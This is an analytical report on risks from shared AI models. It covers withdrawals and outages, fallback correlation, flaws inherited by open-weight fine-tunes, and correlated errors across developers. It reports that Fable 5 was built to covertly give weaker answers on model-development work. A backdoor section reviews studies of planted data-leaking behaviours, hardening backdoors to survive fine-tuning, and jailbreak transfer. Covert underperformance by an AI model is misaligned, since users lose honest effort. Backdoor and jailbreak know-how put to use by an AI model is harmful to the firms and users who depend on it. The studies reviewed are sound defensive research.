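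Companies do not always tell customers when they limit a model's capabilities. At its launch, Fable 5 was designed to give weaker answers when it detected work on building advanced language models, without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic then apologised and promised to notify users in future, but kept the restriction.

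### Retirements and cut-offs

Developers and resellers also withdraw models on purpose, usually with notice. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September, including four Claude models. It suggested Sonnet 5 as the replacement for both Sonnet models and the same three newer models as replacements for both Opus models. Firms that had been using four different Claude models could therefore end up on two. Customers also had to move by the same date, so any problem with a replacement would appear in many products at about the same time.

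A reseller can withdraw a model while its developer still offers it. Two days after GitHub removed Opus 4.6, Anthropic still listed it on its status page. A Copilot customer who needed that model could in principle have bought it directly from Anthropic, but would have had to rebuild the connection.

A developer can also withdraw its models from a single customer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX, which sells the competing Grok models, had bought Cursor. Such a cut-off also affects everyone who writes software with the customer's product. Cursor had about eleven weeks' warning, compared with a month for Copilot customers and less than five hours for Fable 5's users. It also has its own model, Composer, which OpenAI cannot switch off.

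### Version pinning and automatic fallback

One common defence against these events is version pinning. Developers often offer a model under a general name, which they redirect to newer versions, and under dated names that always refer to the same weights. A firm that pins its application uses a dated name, so the model changes only when the firm chooses. When OpenAI updated the GPT-4o version in ChatGPT, firms that used an older dated version through the API kept the old behaviour.

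Pinning also spreads risk between firms because they move to a new version at different times. If the new version has a fault, the first firms to adopt it may discover it before the rest have switched. An article in the National Law Review describes the danger of automatically adopting the latest model. A firm that did this might have moved to Fable 5 on 9 June and lost it on 12 June, while a firm that had pinned Opus 4.8 would have seen no change.

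The second defence is automatic fallback, in which the application's software sends a request to a backup model whenever the main one returns an error. How much this helps depends on the error correlation ρ between the two models. If each is down with probability p, then on days when the main model is down the backup is also down with probability

p + ρ(1 − p).

Suppose a firm uses one model and keeps a second as a backup, and each is down on 1% of days. If the correlation ρ between their outages is 0.1, the backup is down on about 11% of the days when the firm needs it. If ρ is 0.5, the backup is down on about half of those days, and the firm loses both models on about one day in 200.

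These correlations are invented, but incidents at Anthropic show that models from one developer do fail together. For 37 minutes on 16 June 2026, during the Fable 5 suspension, about 10% of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4692* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status page. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* records a fault on 3 September that affected Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. A firm that used Opus 4.8 as the backup for Fable 5 was protected from the June suspension but had errors on both models in September. A backup from another developer should fail with the main model less often, although some outages hit several providers at once.

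| Event | Pinning a dated version | Backup from the same developer | Backup from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order against one model | No help | Helps | Helps |
| Developer cuts off one customer | No help | No help | Helps |
| Retirement of a model | Delays the change until the retirement date | Helps | Helps |
| Outage across a developer's models | No help | Little help | Helps, unless both developers are down |
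| Update that changes the weights | Helps | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| Serving fault or new filter | No help | Not triggered | Not triggered |

Fallback software switches to a backup model only when it receives an error message, so bad answers do not trigger it. A firm has to test for bad answers itself, for example by sending the model the same questions every day and comparing the results. Even daily tests may miss a fault like Anthropic's in August 2025, which at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred. If the tests find a problem, the firm can switch to its backup by hand.

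Switching to a backup model can also change an application's behaviour, since the backup may respond differently to instructions written for the main model. The National Law Review article advises firms to check their validation procedures, data-handling rules and promises to customers before switching models. Firms have little time for this during an outage, so they have to test the backup beforehand. Applications can also stay on the backup after the emergency ends. Cosmic told its customers in July that agents it had moved to Opus 4.8 during the suspension would stay there until someone moved them back.

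### What a developer can see

A closed model's developer receives requests from many applications, so it can notice misuse that individual customers may miss. Suppose an attacker tries a new jailbreak once on each of a hundred applications. Each firm sees one strange request and may ignore it, but the developer sees all hundred and can recognise the pattern. It can then block the technique for everyone, including firms the attacker has not reached yet.

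Anthropic stored prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days, but stored none from its other models in Copilot. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that retention helps the company study jailbreaks and stop successful attacks quickly, and admits that it has "real costs" with customers. GitHub kept the model switched off for business customers until an administrator accepted the retention. When Fable 5.1 arrived in September, GitHub (2026) offered approved enterprises temporary access without any retention. Continued use after that will require EFS, a system that combines automated monitoring with the option for eligible customers to hold the stored data and the encryption keys themselves.

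The episodes of 2025 and 2026 offer little direct evidence that a provider's wider view of requests prevents failures. Amazon's researchers tested the model and found the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 order, and Anthropic has not reported that its monitoring caught it first. Anthropic received every request sent to its own servers in August 2025, yet it took weeks to trace the three faults. It explained that its evaluations had missed the decline because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

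Abuse may be easier to spot than a drop in quality, because attackers tend to reuse techniques that work, while a slightly worse model gives each user a different bad answer. If so, central monitoring should help more against attacks than against faults like those of August 2025. Customers who insist on zero retention protect their conversations from the developer, but the developer then has less evidence if someone attacks their application.

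## How much of a flaw in an open base model survives in its fine-tunes?

Firms that build on the same open-weight model share its weights and any flaws in them, although no common operator could withdraw the model from all of them. Many train their copies further, each on different data. If that training usually removed the flaws, the fine-tunes would fail fairly independently, but if the flaws remained, a thousand fine-tunes would spread risk little better than a thousand copies of the base model.

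The inheritance rate, h, is the share of a base model's derivatives that still have a given flaw of the base. The rate varies by flaw, so a base could pass on nearly all its wrong answers but only some of its other weaknesses.

### Why derivatives resemble their base

Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights only in small steps, and its dataset is usually tiny compared with the mostly web text used for pretraining. Many developers use LoRA, a method that needs less computing power and trains a small set of extra weights while leaving the original weights unchanged.

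Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared models by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Fine-tunes of the same base typically score 0.99 or more against one another. Copies compressed by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits (for example, four instead of sixteen), also stay close to the original. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Merges combine the weights of several models, usually fine-tunes of a single base, so all of those models may have the same flaw.

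*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) gives similar results for GPT-2, a small, older OpenAI model. Compressed and LoRA copies scored at least 0.996 for similarity to their base, where 1 is a perfect match. Copies with full fine-tuning or with some weights removed scored at least 0.855. Distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's output, scored near zero. The weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made from Qwen, should therefore still resemble Qwen's, but learning from R1's output should not make them resemble R1's.

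Models with similar weights can give different answers, because many small changes can add up. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compared five models with their compressed copies. One of them, Teuken-7B, correctly answered 68.9% of a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and a 4-bit copy correctly answered 68.7%. But 4.84% of the answers had changed, about 2.5% from right to wrong and 2.3% from wrong to right. The copy therefore still got wrong about 93% of the questions the base got wrong. If other compressed copies behaved the same way, h for an average mistake would be about 0.93.

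The compressed copy differed more in its probabilities than in its answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and compression had moved 56% of the total probability to different tokens. Compression could therefore strengthen or weaken a rare behaviour without changing accuracy scores much.

### Ordinary weaknesses and biases

A jailbreak that works on a base model often works on its fine-tunes. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made five fine-tunes of each of eight open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, for general instructions, mathematics or coding. With one standard method, jailbreak prompts found on a base worked on its fine-tunes between 9% and 40% of the time, with an average of 22%. Prompts found by searching on each fine-tune directly worked 30% to 70% of the time, with an average of 50%, so searching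 only on the base gave a little under half the success rate.

These percentages understate inheritance, because Tan and colleagues counted a prompt that failed on the base as a failure to transfer. The result also depends on how the prompts were found. A method that the team designed for such transfer raised the share to between 63% and 89%, so much of the fine-tunes' apparent resistance came from the weakness of the standard method. But prompts that the standard method found on other models worked 13% of the time on average, so the base cannot account for all the vulnerability that its fine-tunes share.

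Fine-tuned models also inherit biases from their base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times each with different random settings. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned.

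Fine-tuning still strongly affected the strength of each bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo's score for one reasoning bias rose from 0.00 before its original fine-tuning to 0.53 after it, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. A firm that tested only the base models would have found almost no bias of this type. Itzhak and colleagues measured how alike the models were, not what share of the biases each one kept, so their work supports inheritance but doesn't give a value for h. It also covers only four base models, none newer than 2024.

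### Backdoors after further training

A planted behaviour may be no easier to remove than a bias, even though it has no use in ordinary work. In the best-known early test, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a tendency to write insecure code under certain conditions and then gave the models safety training. The behaviour survived, and in one case it became slightly more frequent. They thought the increase might be noise or a result of the models' growing ability.

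That experiment followed a model through its developer's own safety training, whereas firms that build on open models adapt somebody else's weights to a new job. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) simulated this with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion weights that leaked confidential user data when a hidden condition was met. They trained the models on up to 5,000 clean examples, mostly of general software use, and the leak still occurred in more than 90% of tests. In a web-browsing test it still occurred every time, even though the clean data came from the same source as the original training set.

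Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Over three rounds, the models' success at ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which a model could do while also leaking the data. But the team had planted the behaviour heavily before the clean fine-tuning, so its figures are probably near the upper end of what a real firm would face.

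Two studies from 2026 found much less persistence. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, cut a planted behaviour to about 40%. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen coding models that initially misbehaved in 100% of tests. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of software tasks cut that rate to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning then barely changed it. Each rate comes from 100 tests, so a change of a point or two isn't meaningful.

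Zhan and colleagues also made a version of each model that they had hardened to survive later training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the hardened behaviour had a rate of 74% after fine-tuning, compared with 20% for the ordinary version. A firm can probably count on routine fine-tuning to weaken a crude backdoor, but not one planted by an attacker who expected the fine-tuning. The team also found that more strongly planted behaviours survived better, which may explain part of the gap between its results and those of Boisvert and colleagues.

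A flaw may also enter during pretraining, before the model is turned into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on a corpus that contained planted material, then put them through the usual later training stages with clean data. One planted behaviour appeared in 13.1% of tests in a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Another reached only 10.5% in the largest model. If this growth with size continued, large base models would be more exposed than small ones, but three small models are weak evidence that it would.

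Hu and colleagues counted a test as a success if the behaviour appeared in at least one of 32 tries. This suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes the rates look high compared with those of the other studies. If each try independently succeeds with probability s, at least one of 32 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)³². A rate of 92.7% then corresponds to about 8% per try, and a rate of 10.5% to about 0.35%. The actual averages per try may be higher, since some test questions are more likely than others to bring out the behaviour.

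| Study | Model | Further training, all on clean data | Share of tests in which the behaviour remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 and 7 billion weights | Up to 5,000 examples, mostly of general software use | Above 90% |
| Wen and colleagues | Open language model | News classification | About 40% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 5,000 records of software tasks | 8% (hardened: 21%) |
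| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | The same | 20% (hardened: 74%) |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | The same | 7% (hardened: 37%) |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3 design, 4 billion, trained from scratch | The developer's full later training | 92.7% or 10.5%, in at least one of 32 tries |

Compression has less predictable effects. Hussain, Alipour and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs*, planted a behaviour in two models that write database queries. Compressing Llama-2-7B made no consistent difference to how often the behaviour appeared. Code Llama-7B misbehaved about as often at 8 bits as it did uncompressed, but at least 20% less often at 4 bits. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested models that read both images and text. At 4 bits, one of them still showed a planted behaviour in 96% of tests, while in several others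 compression removed the behaviour but also ruined the model's normal work. A firm that compresses a model to save memory therefore cannot assume that it has removed a backdoor.

### What has turned up in widely used models

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. Other findings concern models as their developers released them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, so an independent replication would be valuable. If the finding is right, every firm that fine-tunes R1-0528 starts with weak safeguards, and the results of Tan and colleagues suggest that many would still have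 them after fine-tuning.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese content rules than a backdoor, though the two look much alike from the outside. The cause matters for deciding whether to trust DeepSeek, but customers receive the same insecure code either way.

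Neither organisation reported a deliberate backdoor, and no confirmed case in a dominant open base model appears to be public. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary tests may not reveal one. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on standard tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. But planting a backdoor sometimes makes a model much worse. Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software tasks before they planted the behaviour and 6.7% afterwards, so few firms would choose it for coding.

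### How many derivatives can one flaw reach?

People often warn that one flaw in a popular base model could reach thousands of fine-tunes. The number of derivatives in real use that a flaw reaches is

R = D × u × h,

where D is the number of derivatives of the flawed weights, u is the share of them in real use and h is the inheritance rate.

D depends on where the flaw is. If it came from training data that Alibaba used for every Qwen model, D could be as high as 151,448, the number of Qwen derivatives Hugging Face counted in August 2026. If the flaw is in only one model's weights, D is far smaller. Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models, so the average is at most about 330 derivatives per model, though popular models have many more.

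Nobody has measured u. About 14% of all models on Hugging Face have had 200 or more downloads, and counting all of these as in use would give a generous estimate. The experiments don't measure h either, so the table uses the success rates of single attempts in its place. R then becomes the average number of derivatives in use on which one attempt would work. The table's rates of 7%, 40% and 90% are roughly the lowest rate that Zhan and colleagues found for an ordinary backdoor, the rate that Wen and colleagues found, and the rate that Boisvert and colleagues found.

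| Where the flaw is | Derivatives (D) | In use, at u = 14.4% | R at 7% | R at 40% | R at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Qwen model | 151,448 | about 21,800 | 1,500 | 8,700 | 19,600 |
| One popular base (invented figure) | 10,000 | 1,440 | 100 | 580 | 1,300 |
| One average Qwen model | 330 | 48 | 3 | 19 | 43 |

A flaw that runs through a whole model family could therefore plausibly reach thousands of derivatives in use. A backdoor in one set of weights could do so only if the base were unusually popular. To reach even 1,000 derivatives in use, the base would need about 7,700 derivatives if the backdoor survived in 90% of them, 17,400 at 40% and 99,000 at 7%. These estimates also fall sharply under a stricter definition of use. If only 1% of derivatives run in a real product, then at 40% survival a flaw in every Qwen model would reach about 600 of those in products, and the flaw in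 the hypothetical popular base would reach 40.

In the table, D varies by a factor of more than 400, but h varies by a factor of only 13. So finding out which weights contain a flaw would narrow the estimate more than another experiment on persistence would, at least until someone counts the derivatives in use.

The stand-ins also depend on what counts as a flaw "still working". After fine-tuning, all three of Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoored models misbehaved in some tests, but none did in more than half. So h is 1 if occasional success counts and 0 if the flaw must work more often than not. Occasional successes matter to an attacker who can try repeatedly, because at a 20% success rate, ten independent tries give an 89% chance of at least one success. For a fault that harms ordinary users by accident, the rate per use is the better guide.

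The value of h also depends on the mix of compressed copies and fine-tunes. Suppose that a flaw survives in 90% of compressed copies and 20% of fine-tunes. Laufer and colleagues found 13 compressed copies for every five fine-tunes among Granite 3.1's direct children, a mix that would give an h of about 0.71. If Hugging Face's total for Qwen includes all 28,531 compressed copies in the GGUF format, these make up about 19% of it, and the same assumptions give an h of about 0.33. The true figure would be higher, because compressed models also come in other formats. The thousands of fine-tunes in the warning therefore include many models that nobody has fine-tuned, though these are probably the most likely to have the flaw.

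Fine-tunes of fine-tunes complicate the estimate further. The evidence does not suggest that each round of training removes the same share of a behaviour. If each round kept 40%, only about 6% would remain after three, but in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, the first round of clean training accounted for most of the reduction and reinforcement learning for almost none. More fine-tuning on the same data further lowered the rate of the behaviour in the 7-billion-weight model without eliminating it. A flaw might therefore persist at a low level through many generations.

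Some derivatives are missing from the counts. Over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, according to research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Their own tool found the correct parent for all 13 derived models in a small test, but it needs access to the weights, and some parentage is disputed even when the weights are available. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Patterns in the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the claim. If the group was right, Pangu Pro could share a flaw with Qwen2.5-14B even though no count of Qwen derivatives includes it.

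R also counts every derivative equally, however widely it is used. According to Zhan and colleagues, Cursor's Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then continued its pretraining, fine-tuned it briefly and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning. This is more training than any of the backdoor experiments on existing open models used, so it may also remove more of a flaw. If a flaw in Kimi K2.5 survived, it could affect everyone who writes software with Composer 2.

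## Do models from different developers fail on the same inputs?

A firm worried about inherited flaws can buy a second model from another developer. That should protect the firm from a backdoor in the first model's weights, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Researchers measure this overlap by giving many models the same questions and comparing their errors.

### When two models are both wrong

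Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly using data from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: Stanford's HELM, with 71 models, and one on Hugging Face, with 349. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They excluded questions that either model got right because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

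On HELM, when both models in a pair answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, agreement averaged 42%, compared with 13% by chance. People answering independently would probably also agree more often than chance, because test writers include wrong options that look right to anyone with a common misunderstanding.

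Two models from the same developer agreed more often than otherwise similar models from different developers, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a bigger difference than sharing a developer on HELM, though not on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models, by about 13 points on HELM and about 5 on Hugging Face. A firm that buys the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

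Some of the similarity has no public explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. A customer using both would have had almost no added protection against these errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

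In the preprint *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026), a company researcher, measured the co-failure rate, β, for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. β is the share of questions that every model in the group gets wrong, which agreement between pairs of models does not show.

β sets a ceiling on what a firm can gain by combining models. A router picks one model for each request, a vote returns the most common answer, and a cascade starts with a cheap model and passes harder requests to a better one. Each of these returns an answer that one of the models gave. If every model is wrong, whichever answer the system returns is wrong too, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. The ceiling does not apply to a system that writes a new answer from several drafts.

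All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 0.052 and the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, leaving at most 11 points to gain. On an easier mix of questions, the best of four routers Chen tested captured about 9% of the possible gain, with a margin of error that included zero. Majority votes among three models were on average less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Voting helped when the models were about equally accurate and made different mistakes.

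The average pairwise correlation between models' errors, ρ, does not determine β, although many people use ρ to decide whether to combine models. Suppose three models answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In one case, all three miss question 1, and each also misses a different one of the other three questions. In the other case, the first model misses questions 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 2 and 3. In both cases, any two models share exactly one error, and every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is 0.25 in the first case, where all three models miss question 1, and zero in the second, where they never all miss the same question.

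Chen used a standard statistical model to predict β, the share of problems that every model fails, from the pairwise correlations. For the 67 models, it predicted 2.1% of the mathematics problems, or about 7 of 330. A version with a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%. The measured share was 5.2%, more than twice either prediction. The predictions were accurate for two models and got worse as the number of models grew.

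Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model for a common reason. Suppose a share π of the questions is like this, and each model gets each of the others wrong independently with probability α. Then m models all fail on a share

β = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

Suppose all models fail on a fraction π of questions, and each model fails independently with probability α on the rest. Then k models all fail on a fraction π + (1 − π)αᵏ of questions. Adding models shrinks the second term but does not change π. With π = 0.05 and α = 0.2, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions and five models all fail on 5.03%, so adding a sixth supplier would barely reduce the rate.

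The estimate depends on only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key, or a grading program that rejects correct answers, would also make it look as if every model got a question wrong. Chen had to regrade all the answers after an early grading program misread some of them. A few such errors among the 17 would shrink the gap between the measured and predicted rates. But 18 models also all failed the same five of 63 hard programming problems, which were graded by whether the code ran correctly. That was again more than the correlations predicted.

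Question format also affects how often every model fails. On multiple-choice science questions, Chen found essentially no question that every model got wrong. With the options removed from 79 of these questions, every model missed the same 10 (12.7%). Guessing explains at least part of the difference. If 50 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a question is less than one in a million. Most applications ask for open answers, so multiple-choice tests probably make failures shared by every model look rarer than they are in use.

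### How much does a second developer add?

In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible outcomes, and the price serves as the group's forecast. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded on questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters by the formula for the effective number. The market got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). Forty copies were worth no more than five copies.

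Across four small open-weight models from different developers, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Begin and colleagues calculate that ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 would be equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. They had only four models, though, and one copy of each would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters.

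In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, errors were slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, also included in the table, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been settled.

| Pairs of models | Error correlation | Independent models that three are worth |
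|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small open model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Small open models, different developers (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Same developer, mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| Different developers, mixed questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 1.6 |
| Same developer, harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Different developers, harder questions (Chen) | 0.38 | 1.7 |
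| Three closed models, different developers (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The tests differ so much that only rows from the same source are comparable. Spiro's 0.77 probably overstates shared mistakes. He defined a forecast's error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from earlier research.

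Most of the reduction in error correlation seems to come from changing the model, and little from changing the developer. In another of Chen's tests, the error correlation was 0.80 among repeated answers from one model and 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. Switching developers lowered the correlation by only 0.07 on the mixed questions and 0.02 on the harder ones.

These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier market-share calculation. A rough illustration uses a correlation of 0.80 between applications that use the same company's model and 0.46 between those that use different companies' models. If every application used one company's model, all of them together would be equivalent to 1.25 independent applications. That number would rise to 1.6 with two equal companies and 1.8 with four, but it would not exceed 2.2 however many companies there were. This estimate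 covers wrong answers, not outages.

### Hard questions or a shared fault?

Models can make the same mistakes without sharing a flaw, because some questions are harder than others. In the invented example below, two models answer 1,000 questions. Each model gets 5% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each group.

| Questions | Number | Errors by each model | Both wrong |
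|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 2 |
| Hard | 200 | 160 | 128 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 130 |
| All, if every question were equally hard | 1,000 | 200 | 40 |

Each model is wrong on 20% of the 1,000 questions, so they would both be wrong on about 40 if their errors were independent and every question were equally difficult. They are both wrong on 130, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, because some questions are harder for both models. Among questions of the same difficulty, their errors are independent.

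In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much question difficulty explains the correlated errors in the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Allowing for difficulty removed most of the excess correlation on HELM and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

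This evidence is inconclusive because the measured correlation depends on which models are used to estimate question difficulty. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, and those models appeared to fail independently. As they added models from other developers, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. If every OpenAI model misses a question and no other models are in the data, the method treats the question as hard, but if some other models answer it correctly, the misses look like a weakness that OpenAI's models share.

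Researchers have proved that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of joint errors, so whether models appear to fail independently depends on which factors the analyst allows and which models and questions are in the data. They advise analysts to justify these choices in advance and to repeat the analysis under every reasonable baseline. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent. On Hugging Face, the models grouped more closely by developer than by what they were good at, which the researchers took as evidence of some monoculture.

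The most striking figure against correlated failure comes from *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), an August 2026 report that has not been peer reviewed. It analysed 27,842 questions and 395 models. The median agreement between pairs of models was 0.498 after adjusting for chance, and the median correlation was −0.018 after also allowing for question difficulty. These are different statistics, so the drop is not purely an effect of difficulty. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to compare. Zinner also estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if most models had learned the same false claim, the method would attribute their shared error to a hard question.

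Zinner then gave 1,500 new questions to ten models and found a small correlation of 0.068 between the failures of models from different families after adjusting for question difficulty. If that were the whole correlation, the ten models would be equivalent to about six independent ones, compared with about two at the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured without adjusting for difficulty. Grouping the models by how they failed did not reproduce the grouping by developer, which also suggests that the number of vendors is a poor guide to independence. Joint failures rose 4.3-fold in a separate stress test with severely conflicting instructions, though Zinner does not claim that such conflicts are common in practice.

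The cause may make no difference to the person who gets the wrong answer. In the invented example, someone who gets a wrong answer from the first model and then asks the second gets another wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 20% if the errors were independent.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring at 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have had no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a language model picked at random, about 20% had none. Some of that 20% may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable for the job. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low would gain little by applying to more firms.

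The way to prevent joint errors depends on their cause. If a question is hard for any system, the remedy is a better model or a human check. If the models have learned the same mistake, for example from shared training data, a model with different training might get the answer right. Item response theory cannot distinguish these cases using only right and wrong answers.

### What happened when programmers tried this

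Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, written by students at two universities without contact between the programmers. Across a million random test cases, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

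In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five AI coding agent products, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an initial check. In tests on a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

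Many of the failures had the same cause. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Programs from several agents made this mistake, in all three languages. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Two of the agents ran Google models, so different agents do not always mean different developers.

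Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. The other 47 averaged about 173. Eighteen of those 47 each failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. About 31% of all possible groups of three include at least two of the eighteen, and 32% of the groups failed at least once, so voting seems to have failed mostly where two of the three programs had similar faults. The programs written by OpenAI's Codex had no failures, so any one of them would have been enough without voting.

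A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. It tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Changing the language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model. Programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed size, where a backup would be most useful.

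Groups of five programs from the same model were still more reliable overall (0.94) than mixed groups (0.91). Nogueira and colleagues kept only programs that passed three basic tests, so the strongest models probably supplied more of the same-model groups. A firm choosing between one strong model and a mix of models may do better with the strong one, even though its failures are more alike.

Nogueira's team also found that stronger models overlapped less with other models in the tests they failed. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models make more similar errors, but the two teams measured different things. Nogueira's team compared which tests the programs failed, whereas Kim's team took questions that both models got wrong and checked whether they chose the same wrong answer. Two strong models could share few failures and still give the same answer whenever they did fail together.

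### Open models against closed ones

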